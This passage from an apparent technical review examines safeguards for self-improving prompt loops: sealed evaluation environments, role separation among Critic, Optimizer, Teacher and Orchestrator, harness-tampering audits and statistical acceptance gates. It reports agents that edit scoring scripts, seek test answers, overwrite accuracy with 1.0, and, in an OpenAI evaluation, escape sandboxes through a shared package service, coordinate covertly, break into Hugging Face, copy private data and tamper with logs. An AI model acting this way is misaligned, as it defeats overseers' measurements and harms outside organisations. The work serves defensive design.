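The language models were also very small, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The study counts any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so it could count a weak model that edits whichever files it sees, with no plan to cheat. Some of the edits did inflate scores, since reported scores in the unprotected episodes were often well above the trusted ones. But the results can't show whether an edit was deliberate fraud or a clumsy change that happened to raise the score, and the loop would keep the patch either way.

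None of the natural agents made a logged attempt to use the test data, so locking the scorer worked as well for them as using both protections. Wahi's agents, by contrast, tried to get the answers. The tools may explain the difference, since his agents could browse a folder and open whatever they found, while an agent in *RewardHackingAgents* had to write training code that opened the test file. A builder cannot safely choose one protection based on how one set of agents behaved.

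Locking the scorer made natural episodes 25 to 31 per cent longer at the median, so a four-hour run would take at least five hours. Blocking the test data alone added only a few per cent. Using both protections added only about 2 per cent for the control agent, which made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted checks that active agents trigger. Another possible cause is that some tampered scripts saved time by printing a number instead of running the real evaluation. Part of the overhead would then be the time the evaluation normally takes.

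### When the isolation fails

Atinafu and Cohen excluded attacks on the operating system and other escapes from the workspace. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows why that exclusion is harder to justify as models get stronger. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. The agents worked in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off internet access for some tasks, and in most settings it intended the agents to have no contact with one another. It did let them use an internal service for installing software packages.

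Despite the isolation, agents exchanged messages through the shared service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents copied private evaluation data that Hugging Face was hosting. OpenAI says attempts to find solutions online were a main cause of the incident.

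Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour. METR published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the unsanctioned channel. The agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose.

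The extra days of work gained the agents nothing. They had learned from the published ExploitGym paper and code that the scorer might check how an agent obtained the hidden string. OpenAI's internal version had no such check, so it would already have accepted the strings that most of the agents had. A harness can keep agents from reaching its scorer, but it can't hide how the scorer works if its code is public. Here the public code also helped the agents work out the answers.

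Agents that were stuck played a large part in the OpenAI incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before then, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Wahi's agent also began to search its folder when it found the task ambiguous. Agents may therefore be most likely to expose a gap in the seal on tasks they can't solve honestly, including those with a faulty reference answer.

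OpenAI also found that agents had searched for hidden files and evaluation code increasingly often during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it. The training changed the model's weights, but a loop that revises prompts could select for the same behaviour if its test is leaky.

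An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, before the July evaluations (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The people who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Starting each test in a fresh workspace does not remove leftover state if all the workspaces share a service that can store it.

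Other isolation failures came to light that summer. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the British government's AI safety laboratory disclosed incidents on the same day. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained access to real organisations. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout points out that some of these models did not have to defeat a barrier. In some tests, configuration errors had left a route to the internet open, while the model had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation.

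Most improvement loops are less exposed than these evaluations. OpenAI ran highly capable models with reduced safeguards on tasks that required them to attack software. A contract reviewer that can only return text cannot attack its sandbox. A coding agent is closer to OpenAI's case, because it has to run programs and often needs to install packages. OpenAI has promised more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. A builder can reduce the risk further by copying the required packages into the workspace beforehand, so the agent does not need a shared service to get them.

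The harness can also check that the environment is sealed before each run. A short program inside the environment tries to reach an outside address and to open a file that should be out of reach, and the harness starts the run only if both attempts fail. This would catch many configuration errors, including a network connection left open by mistake. It would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through flaws that a routine connection test would not have checked for.

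## Splitting diagnosis, proposal, approval and application

A sealed test environment limits what the system under test can reach, but the loop around it still has to read test cases, write prompts, run tests and save files. A single model with all of these powers could push a bad patch through on its own. In Wahi's design, PROCTOR divides the powers among four components so that none can complete a corrupt change alone.

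Three of the components are language models: the Critic explains why the current prompt fails, the Optimizer writes a patch, and the Teacher approves or rejects it. The Orchestrator does everything else.

| Component | Sees training cases | Sees holdout cases | Proposes patches | Approves or rejects | Runs tests | Changes the prompt file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Yes, the failures | No | No, diagnosis only | No | No | No |
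| Optimizer | Permitted | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Teacher | Yes, the failures | No | No | Yes, by reading | No | No |
| Orchestrator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by fixed checks and pass rates | Yes | Yes |

The Optimizer's main input is the Critic's diagnosis, though the design lets all three models see training cases.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose 80 of the contract reviewer's 100 clauses are training cases, and the current prompt passes 56 of them. The Orchestrator sends the Critic the prompt and the 24 failures. The Critic returns a diagnosis that the reviewer looks at the initial term and ignores renewals. The Optimizer then writes a patch that adds two worked examples and one sentence telling the reviewer to count renewals towards the term.

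The patch goes first to the mechanical checks, which reject it because they allow only one new example. The Orchestrator sends the exact reason for the rejection back to the Optimizer, which removes an example. This pre-apply retry happens before the Teacher receives the patch, so the loop doesn't grade a patch that a simple count can reject.

The Teacher then grades the text on whether the rule is concise, applies beyond the training cases, and leaves the prompt's structure intact, and whether the reviewer could follow it. Suppose the remaining example names a real supplier from one of the failed clauses. The Teacher rejects it as too specific, and the Optimizer replaces the name with a placeholder. The new draft goes back through the mechanical checks before the Teacher reads it again, because the revision may break a rule that the earlier draft obeyed.

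The Teacher approves the new draft. The Orchestrator applies it and reruns the training clauses, but only 53 now pass. The reviewer catches automatic renewals, but it also flags renewals that need both parties' consent. The Orchestrator sends the newly failed clauses to the Critic, which works out what the patch broke, and the Optimizer adds an exception for renewals by consent. The Teacher receives both the old and the new failures with this draft, because if it saw only the old ones, it might reject the exception as irrelevant.

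Each of the three retry loops allows three attempts. If the attempts run out, the iteration ends and the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt. The preprint doesn't specify whether the count restarts when a draft returns to an earlier check. If it does, and the first draft counts as an attempt, one iteration could go through 27 drafts (3 × 3 × 3). If it doesn't, the limit is seven drafts, with two failures at each of the three stages and one last draft. The difference matters because the Optimizer retains the Teacher's objections between drafts, and each one gives it more information about what the Teacher will accept.

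### Why the Critic can't write and the models forget

Wahi bars the Critic from writing prompt text because a model that both diagnoses and edits can invent an explanation to suit the edit it was going to make anyway. In the contract loop, a model that tends to add examples might conclude that the reviewer fails for lack of examples. Wahi's code-quality judge had a similar fault when it gave its score before its reasons. The argument is plausible, but Wahi reports no comparison with a single model doing both jobs, so we can't tell from his data how much the split helps.

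This boundary is also hard to enforce because the harness can stop the Critic from opening a file but can't easily distinguish a diagnosis from a proposal. For example, "The prompt never tells the reviewer to count renewals" is a diagnosis, but it nearly states the fix. The Critic also has some influence over the mechanical checks. If it reports that the prompt needs restructuring, the limit on instruction edits rises from two to five.

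Each iteration starts with new copies of the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher, which have no memory of earlier iterations. Lessons from earlier iterations are kept in the prompt and a scorecard, both of which people can read. The Orchestrator records pass rates, retries, decisions and a summary of each patch in the scorecard. Wahi wants to avoid a slow drift in which a model's accumulated beliefs, rather than the measurements, shape its proposals. If the Optimizer forms a false belief about what the lawyers want, that belief can outlast the iteration only by getting into the prompt or the scorecard, where a lawyer could notice it.

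Macedo describes a simpler version of the same idea, known as the Ralph loop. A short script repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt with an empty context, and the agent's progress is saved only in files.

After a rollback, the next iteration begins with the same prompt and the same failures. The new Critic and Optimizer don't remember the rejected patch, so they may well produce much the same one. PROCTOR stops after three iterations without improvement on the training cases, so a run could end after trying one bad idea three times. The scorecard has the information to prevent this, but Wahi doesn't describe the Orchestrator sharing it with the Optimizer.

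### Two keys

Computer security has had a principle called separation of privilege since the 1970s. A lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and deceiving one of them isn't enough to open it. Accounting has a similar rule, separation of duty, under which the employee who approves a payment can't also make it. In 1987, Clark and Wilson included this rule in a model of computer integrity, in which whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it.

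Such rules need to be enforced, so PROCTOR's harness fixes the three models' permissions when it sets up their roles. It gives them no write access, no outside connections and no way to start other agents. The last restriction is necessary because a Critic that could start an agent with file tools would in effect have file tools itself. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that models did not keep to instructions to seek approval, and that a gate outside the model worked far better. Jing also notes that the separation fails if agents can approve one another.

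*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents that extend themselves, applies the principle to programs. It describes a scheme in which no party both writes and runs a program. Each approval is tied to the program's exact bytes, so it can't be used for a different version. The system enforces some separations for every agent, such as the rule that an agent can grant powers to agents it creates but never to itself. Other separations are optional, including the one between the agent that builds a program and the agent that runs it.

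### Is the Orchestrator a model or a program?

PROCTOR's Orchestrator both judges and acts, although Wahi claims that no component does both. It runs the mechanical checks, uses the pass rate to decide whether a patch worked, and changes the prompt file. Wahi also assigns it correctness, one of the five dimensions in his rubric. His claim holds only if "judging" means forming an opinion and the Orchestrator does nothing but apply fixed rules.

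That would be true of an ordinary program, but the Orchestrator may not be one. Wahi calls it a "coordinating agent" and says that every agent in his work ran on the same model family. Its rule against reading or printing individual holdout failures also sounds like an instruction to a model. But he also says that code and configuration determine the behaviour of every safeguard, and his token count for one run lists the Critic, Optimizer, Teacher and test suite but not the Orchestrator. A language model probably coordinates the loop and calls fixed scripts for the checks, though Wahi doesn't make this clear in the preprint.

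The design is much safer if the Orchestrator is a program than if it is a model. The wording of a patch can't make a program ignore its rules, although a program can have bugs, such as the error-handling code that recorded a 3 for every missing rating. A model in this role would have every power in the table except proposing patches, and restricting the other three models wouldn't protect against its mistakes. It could skip a check, misreport a pass rate or include a holdout case in the Critic's instructions. Wahi says that the Orchestrator can apply only patches that have passed the checks and the Teacher's review, but the Orchestrator runs the checks and receives the Teacher's verdict, so the division of roles can't enforce that limit.

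A builder can avoid the problem by giving the final steps to a small program that no model can edit. The program would run the checks, confirm that the Teacher's approval carries the hash of the exact patch, run the tests and update the prompt. A model could still pass messages between the other roles, but it would have no write access. This design would also fit Clark and Wilson's rule, because a person would certify the program and the loop would only run it.

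*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform for improving deployed agents that works partly in this way. No caller can skip the evaluation, and the platform deploys nothing if the evaluation fails or can't run. The platform can admit or reject a change automatically, but it requires a person to decide when it lacks a measurement that its rule requires or when the old version no longer exists. The second condition would make sense for PROCTOR too, since PROCTOR's rollback needs an intact copy of the last good prompt.

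### Separate roles on one model family

Separating roles adds little security if the models filling them miss the same errors. PROCTOR's Teacher and the models it supervises come from one family, and Wahi says they differ in authority, not in competence, so they may share blind spots.

Suppose one patch in ten has a serious flaw, and the Teacher misses a fifth of serious flaws. If its misses are unrelated to the Optimizer's mistakes, 2 per cent of all patches will be flawed and approved. If the Optimizer makes only mistakes that the Teacher can't see, the figure is 10 per cent. Wahi has no data from mixed families to show where PROCTOR falls between these figures.

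Macedo recommends using a different model as the judge and giving it a separate context, because a judge that shares context with the maker can raise its scores while quality stays flat. In PROCTOR, the Teacher doesn't share the Optimizer's conversation, but the two models come from the same family. Rerunning the tests can catch a flaw that both models missed, but it helps less with the reviewer's explanations, because the LLM judge that grades them also belongs to that family.

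Of the fifty loops in Macedo's catalogue, 39 use a single agent, nine separate the maker from the checker, and two have a manager with helpers. The large number of single-agent loops is less worrying because most of the loops that rely mainly on a model judge have a separate checker or critic.

### Loops that can edit their own harness

PROCTOR's Optimizer can propose changes only to a prompt. Some other systems let the optimiser rewrite the code that runs an agent, scores it and stores the results, so one component holds most of the powers listed in PROCTOR's table. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined what such systems did to their own code.

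"Harness tampering" refers to changes that raise a measured score without improving the agent, or that break a condition the harness should meet. In one example, most of a large change is harmless, but two lines replace the true accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

The researchers classify each case by the condition it breaks and the step where it occurs, which can be execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation (carrying material into later iterations). The seven conditions could fail in the contract loop as follows.

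| Condition | Possible failure in the contract loop |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score rewards correct formatting instead of correct verdicts |
| Representational fidelity | The log shows 74 passes when there were 66 |
| Procedural integrity | The loop keeps a patch without the required rerun |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | The optimiser reads the lawyers' verdicts |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | An edit changes the lawyers' verdicts |
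| Provenance and source attribution | The log gives one prompt another prompt's score |
| Required-set completeness | The score leaves out the ten hardest clauses |

The replaced accuracy figure is a failure of representational fidelity in recording. The labels don't depend on intent or on whether the edit helped the new version win. A bug that attaches a score to the wrong version counts as tampering, just as a faked score does.

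Real harness changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues built a test from recorded changes in three systems. They had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert matched pairs of edits with the same location and apparent purpose. Only one edit in each pair broke a condition. Other models then had to find the bad edits within the full change.

Sol found 86.7 per cent of the bad edits and Claude Opus 5 found 84.2 per cent, and each wrongly flagged a little over 9 per cent of the harmless ones. A smaller model the team trained for the task found 83.4 per cent, but it also flagged 81.2 per cent of the harmless edits, which makes it nearly useless on its own. GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent. Running Luna on the test cost about $8, compared with $244 for Sol, and the team chose Luna to audit the public records of five real systems.

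| System | What it changes | Iterations | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 130 | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the search process | About 450 | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | A pool of coding agents | 141 | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces | 54 | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | Agent workflows | 115 | 18.3% | 0.18 |

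The iteration counts follow from the paper's totals and averages. ScientistOne is a borderline case because its agents change their workspaces but don't evolve a harness.

These percentages may include false alarms, so they are not rates of proven tampering. The 6.3 per cent false-positive rate applies to each harmless edit, and one iteration can contain many. If the errors are independent, an iteration with three harmless edits has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and an iteration with ten has a 48 per cent chance. False alarms alone could produce AFlow's figure at about three edits per iteration, while ADAS's figure would require about 29. Systems that make more edits per iteration will also look worse, even if each edit is equally sound.

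Luna also missed a quarter of the planted edits, so it probably missed some real ones, which would make the true rates higher. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits may set off fewer false alarms.

The auditor, Luna, is a language model from the same family as the model that wrote the planted edits, so both might be wrong in the same way about what tampering looks like. Claude Opus 5, from a different company, found more of the planted edits than Luna did, so models outside the family could recognise them too. It is harder to know whether real tampering resembles the planted edits. The team checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the main text doesn't give the share that were correct.

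Luna was much worse at classifying bad edits than at finding them. It identified the right part of the harness for 40.2 per cent of the planted edits and the right condition for 46.0 per cent, counting missed edits as wrong. This weakens the paper's comparisons between systems, such as its finding that 59 per cent of the cases in HyperAgents involve evaluation and 48 per cent of those in AFlow involve provenance.

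Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the best agent in each run. These agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents, 3.5 in DGM and 0.3 in AFlow. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. The ADAS records were too incomplete to trace.

If the findings are real, choosing the best-scoring agent does not remove tampering, but the figures don't show that it favours tampering either. At HyperAgents' average of 0.94 findings per iteration, an agent descended through five or six ordinary changes would have about 5.2 findings. For DGM, three changes would be enough. Any false alarm in an early ancestor also counts again in every descendant.

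The audit covered only each system's main runs, not runs with parts removed, so it can't show how much a locked harness would have helped. Atinafu and Cohen's locked scorer stopped ordinary agents from tampering with the official score, but each episode began with a fresh workspace, so they did not test whether a lock would still work in a loop that keeps its own edits for a hundred iterations.

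## Acceptance rules that overrule the judge

Locking the harness protects the program that accepts patches, but the program also needs a sound rule for accepting them. PROCTOR's rule has two steps. Let S be the current prompt, p a patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check and 0 if it fails any of them, and T(p) records the Teacher's verdict in the same way. R is the share of training cases that a prompt passes. The Orchestrator applies a patch only if

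M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

which means that both values must be 1. It then keeps the patch only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The first condition is Wahi's rule that a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval. The Teacher's approval only allows the patch to be tried, and the pass rate determines what happens next.

### Four checks that need no judgment

M combines four checks. The last column of the table gives a patch to the contract prompt that would fail each one.

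| Check | What it rejects | A patch that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Example cap | More than one new example | Adds sample clauses on renewals, notice periods and liability |
| Edit cap | More than two instruction edits, or five if the Critic has asked for a restructuring | Rewords the rules on terms, renewals and payment together |
| Tool-leak scan | Text telling the system to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services | Adds "Open the rulebook file before you judge the clause" |
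| Parse-and-contract check | A prompt that no longer parses, or that changes the declared output format or task | Asks for a list of findings instead of one verdict and reason |

The two caps slow down memorisation. Wahi limits examples more strictly because an optimiser can overfit simply by copying a training case into an example. The tool-leak scan keeps out instructions that the system can't follow in a sealed environment, like the one that made Wahi's agents stall. The last check applies the patch provisionally to catch failures like the earlier one, in which changing a record to a list crashed the scoring program.

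The scan compares new text with a list of known phrasings, so "Consult the rulebook before you answer" might get through. More seriously, all four checks test a patch's form, not its effect. The patch that deleted the tax rules added no examples, needed no tools and did not change the output format. If it counted as one or two edits, it would have passed every check. It would also have passed the retention test, because the mislabelled cases raised the score.

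Code could take over at least one more of the Teacher's jobs. Wahi has the Teacher look for stretches of about ten or more words copied from a training case. A short program can find every such stretch, and its rejection would then be binding.

### What each step costs

In one run that Wahi recorded on the 100-case suite, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Running the test suite used about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. The mechanical checks take almost no computation, so it makes sense to run them first, the Teacher next and the test suite last. That way, a patch that fails an early check never reaches the test suite.

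Based on these figures, ten more mechanical checks or a second Teacher would add almost nothing to the cost. The retention test is the step that most needs repeating, but a second run of its test suite would nearly double the cost and take up most of another 14-minute cycle.

### Thirteen logged rejections

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi's deterministic gates logged 13 rejections and reversions. He says each one prevented a corrupted or regressed promotion, but his account supports this for only some of them.

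| Logged event | Count | Did a fixed rule stop a bad patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 | Yes, unless the fall was noise |
| Patch told the system to use tools | 3 | Probably |
| Patch added too many examples | 2 | Unclear, since the Optimizer had permission to add them |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | No, a human found it |
| System passed an impossible case | 1 | No, this exposed copied answers, not a bad patch |

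The placeholder case and the emptied rubric are the same incident. The loop promoted the patch and only a human audit caught it, so it can't count as a success for the gates. The parse-and-contract check would probably stop the same patch now, because the placeholder removed the rating fields from the output format, but it has not yet done so.

Both example-cap rejections came from a mismatch between two files. The instructions shared by PROCTOR's models allow up to three examples and four edits per turn, while the mechanical checks allow one example and two edits. The Optimizer followed its instructions but exceeded a limit they didn't include. Wahi reports the mismatch and regards it as a maintenance hazard. A builder can avoid it by having the harness use one set of limits both to write the instructions and to run the checks.

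That leaves nine events, six of them from the retention test. In the clearest of these six, the pass rate fell from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The suite was probably the nine-case one, which had a baseline of 88.9 per cent, so the patch would have cut its passes from eight to three. Rerun noise of one case can't explain a drop of five. Wahi doesn't give the sizes of the other five falls, and smaller ones might be noise.

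The Teacher had approved all six of these patches. They are good evidence that reading a patch can't replace running it, but the Teacher's error rate can't be calculated from the log because Wahi doesn't report how many patches the Teacher approved in total. The log also can't show how many harmful patches got past every gate.

### Why "does not fall" is a weak test

If noise is as likely to raise the pass rate as to lower it, a patch with no effect survives at least half the time, because the rule also accepts ties.

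Harmful patches can survive too. Wahi's largest suite has 81 training cases. If the current prompt has a 70 per cent chance of passing each one, independently in every run, the measured pass rate has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 81), or 5.1 percentage points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 7.2 points. With that much noise, a patch that lowers the true pass rate by 2 points survives about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a patch that has no effect.

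If the optimiser proposed ten such patches in a row and the harness regraded the old prompt each time, the loop would keep about four of them. The prompt would get about 8 points worse, although no accepted step would be logged as a fall. To cut the chance of keeping one such patch to 5 per cent, the harness would have to run each prompt about 36 times. Each run can take up to 45 million tokens, so testing the patched prompt alone could take 1.6 billion.

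PROCTOR's own noise seems to be smaller, at one case or less in a typical rerun. That would happen if most cases nearly always passed or nearly always failed. With so little noise, the retention test would reject almost any patch that lowers the score by two or more cases. But a patch that does nothing would be kept more often than before, because more comparisons would end in ties. The prompt could fill up with instructions that don't affect the test results but might do harm on contracts the tests don't cover.

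Requiring the pass rate to rise would rule out ties but do little about noise. In the 81-case example, the patch that lowers the pass rate by 2 points would still be accepted about 36 per cent of the time. Where an LLM judge decides which cases pass, more runs would repeat any consistent error in its verdicts.

### Betting against a patch

A better rule would require a minimum strength of evidence before accepting a patch. Ordinary statistical tests fit badly into a loop because they require the number of observations to be fixed in advance. A loop that checks its results after every case and stops when they look good will find false improvements far more often than the test's stated error rate implies.

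E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from data, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the patch is no better than the old prompt. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the simplest example is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under the alternative hypothesis divided by its probability under the null. Multiplying the e-values from successive cases gives a running product called an e-process.

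By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the chance that this total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, plays only fair games and stops if he reaches £20. Fair games can't raise his average holding above £1, so he has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching £20. This limit holds however often he counts his money, which is why statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

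*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked a working version of such a test on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 tasks. The null hypothesis was true in every stream, and α was set at 5 per cent. With the worst of six betting settings, 4.71 per cent of the streams crossed the threshold at any point.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies this to patches. The harness runs the old and new prompts on the same cases and ignores any case where both pass or both fail. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.5 when only the new prompt passes (a win) and by 0.5 when only the old one does (a loss). If the patch is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so each factor averages at most 1. The loop accepts the patch as soon as the total reaches 20, which corresponds to α = 0.05.

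In the first contract example, a patch raised the number of passes from 70 to 74, and the plain loop kept it. Suppose the patch fixed six clauses and broke two. The total would end at 1.5⁶ × 0.5² = 2.8 and peak at 11.4 even if all six wins came first, so PACE would reject the patch. A patch that breaks nothing needs eight wins to be accepted, and one that breaks a single clause may need ten.

The fixed factors, 1.5 for a win and 0.5 for a loss, are the likelihood ratios for a patch that wins 75 per cent of disagreements, so they suit some patches better than others. A patch that wins only 60 per cent is a real improvement, but its total tends to shrink as cases accumulate. Below the break-even point of about 63 per cent, PACE will probably reject an improvement however many cases the builder adds, unless he also chooses smaller bets.

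ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models solving school mathematics problems, using 40 problems to decide which patches to accept and 120 new ones to audit those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that a patch could remove. The ordinary rule of keeping any patch that raised the score accepted about three patches per run, and 30 to 42 per cent of them brought no gain in the audit. PACE accepted only the patch that removed the harmful instruction. Both rules produced the same accuracy gain with the mid-sized model. With the largest model, PACE's average gain was higher and varied much less between runs, but ZayxShawn warns that five runs are too few to establish the higher average.

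When no substantial gain was available and the model's answers varied at random, the ordinary rule accepted 13 to 21 patches per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy as a result. PACE accepted two patches across nine runs, and the reported averages imply that both were useless.

The 5 per cent limit applies to each patch separately. If an optimiser proposes 50 useless patches, PACE could accept two or three of them on average, and the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 92 per cent.

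### One error budget for a whole run

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate that divides a single error budget among all the tests in a run. With a total budget of δ₀, test number k receives

δₖ = δ₀ / (Z k log²(k + 1)),

where Z is about 3.39. The shares add up to δ₀ even if the run never ends. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the first test gets 3.1 per cent, the second 0.6 per cent and the tenth less than 0.03 per cent. In PACE's betting game, a patch would need nine wins without a loss to pass the first test, 13 to pass the second and 21 to pass the tenth.

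Sengupta's gate tests edits to the code and settings around a coding agent. It runs the old and new versions at the same time on the same tasks, with matching random seeds. It then calculates a confidence sequence, a range for the gain that stays valid however often the loop checks it. The gate takes the lower end of this range, subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifted the distribution of scores, and accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. Each decision produces a certificate that records the verdict and how much of the error budget it used.

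Sengupta tested the wider system on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software bugs and the project's own tests decide whether it succeeded. With all its algorithms switched off, the system solved 29 tasks using GPT-5.5 and 24 using GLM 5.2. With the full suite of algorithms on, it solved 34 and 28. Sengupta had left the gate out of the full suite to save time, so these gains are not evidence for it. One round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the rest of the system.

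In a separate run with GPT-5.5, the gate accepted no edits, and the agent solved 36 tasks, more than in any other run. Sengupta attributes this to luck, because the agent had the same settings as in the control run that solved 29. If he is right, two runs of the same configuration can differ by seven tasks, which is more than the gains he credits to the full suite. Alternatively, the system may have benefited from extra attempts, because it saves the best software repair it has found even when the gate rejects the edit that led to it. Under either explanation, the result is not evidence that the gate can identify good edits.

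A simpler gate in the same system produced a more useful result. Many of the agent's code changes failed to apply because an earlier change had already replaced the code the agent was looking for. At first, the cause appeared to be that the agent had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines, so removing them seemed the obvious repair. The system tried this on 34 recorded failures and didn't adopt it because it fixed none of them.

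Other researchers have proved the individual statistical results, but whether their combination still holds when an agent generates its own data and proposals is, in Sengupta's words, an "open conjecture".

### The price of caution

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares several acceptance rules. The researchers ran each rule for 30 rounds, with five repeats, on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. The "greedy" rule accepts any update that raises the validation score. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, an earlier gate, limit the chance of even one false acceptance in a run. TRUST, the researchers' own method, limits the share of accepted updates that are harmful. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

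| Rule | Accepted updates that brought no gain | Real improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false acceptances, but one version accepted only three updates across all its runs and the other accepted none. An error budget for the whole run can therefore leave a loop with almost no chance to improve.

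Nearly half of the updates the greedy rule accepted were useless or harmful, yet its final gain was only about a point below TRUST's, and it beat TRUST in two of the six combinations. It accepted about half of the real improvements, and those evidently outweighed its mistakes. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, with its largest fall from an earlier peak averaging 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the greedy rule. Stability matters more to a company that deploys each new prompt immediately than to one that waits until the end of the run.

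TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than its results. The researchers set the permitted loss at 10 points and the error budget at 30 per cent, so the theorem allows up to 30 per cent of accepted updates, on average, to reduce performance by 10 points or more. The theorem also assumes that the method corrects adequately for reusing the same validation cases, and the team cannot calculate the right correction from the data.

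Before each test in TRUST, an LLM reads the proposed update and the history of the run, then recommends how much of the remaining error budget to use. Bad advice can waste the budget or cause the gate to miss an improvement, but it can't raise the overall limit on harmful acceptances. Wahi wants his judge to have a similar advisory role.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can always reject non-improvements and never miss an available improvement if a proposal's behaviour may depend on the gate's own decision. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no proposals because it required more evidence than its tests could supply, not because of this limit. With limited tests and a known, finite list of proposals, a program can check everything and meet both conditions, but only as measured by those tests.

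### Gates written before the change

A statistical rule is of little use if the program applies it incorrectly or the optimiser can change it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) addresses this with acceptance tests that builders write before they add the capability being tested. Each set of tests checks a claim that a measurement could disprove, and runs as code that returns pass or fail. All the sets run again after every change, so a new feature can't break an older guarantee unnoticed.

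A few rules stay fixed throughout. For example, the system may tighten its own safety policy automatically, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. The optimiser can only write changes to policy rules, in a format that cannot refer to the program that judges those changes.

Soni also tests the checker, since a bug could make it pass everything. For each rule, he deliberately builds a version of the system that breaks it, and the checker must find the fault. In one version, an action can bypass the approval step, and the checker finds the shortest route to the violation, which takes four steps.

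For self-improvement, the gate accepts a change only if it brings a verified gain, so a tie is rejected. The model's own confidence does not count as evidence, and the gate must be able to undo any change in one step. Soni's checker confirmed these rules for all 72 possible inputs to a small model of the gate, and it caught all five deliberately broken versions. In one run with a real language model, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy from 20 to 70 per cent. It rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy.

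The exhaustive check shows that the gate decides correctly when it has correct information about whether a gain is real. It doesn't show that the measurement was right, so a useless patch could still get through on a lucky pass rate. The rise in accuracy comes from a single run, and Soni acknowledges that all his results come from his own tests. Over six further releases, the collection grew from 122 tests to 563, and the original safety rules held without changes. This suggests that the method can keep up with a growing system, but doesn't show that it would survive an outside attack.

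PROCTOR could use the same technique with almost no extra work. One permanent test could submit the emptied rubric and check that it is rejected. Another could submit a patch with three examples, the number the Optimizer's instructions allow, and check that the example cap accepts it. The second test would have failed immediately, exposing the conflicting limits before they caused two of the Optimizer's patches to be rejected.

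## Holdout cases kept from the optimiser

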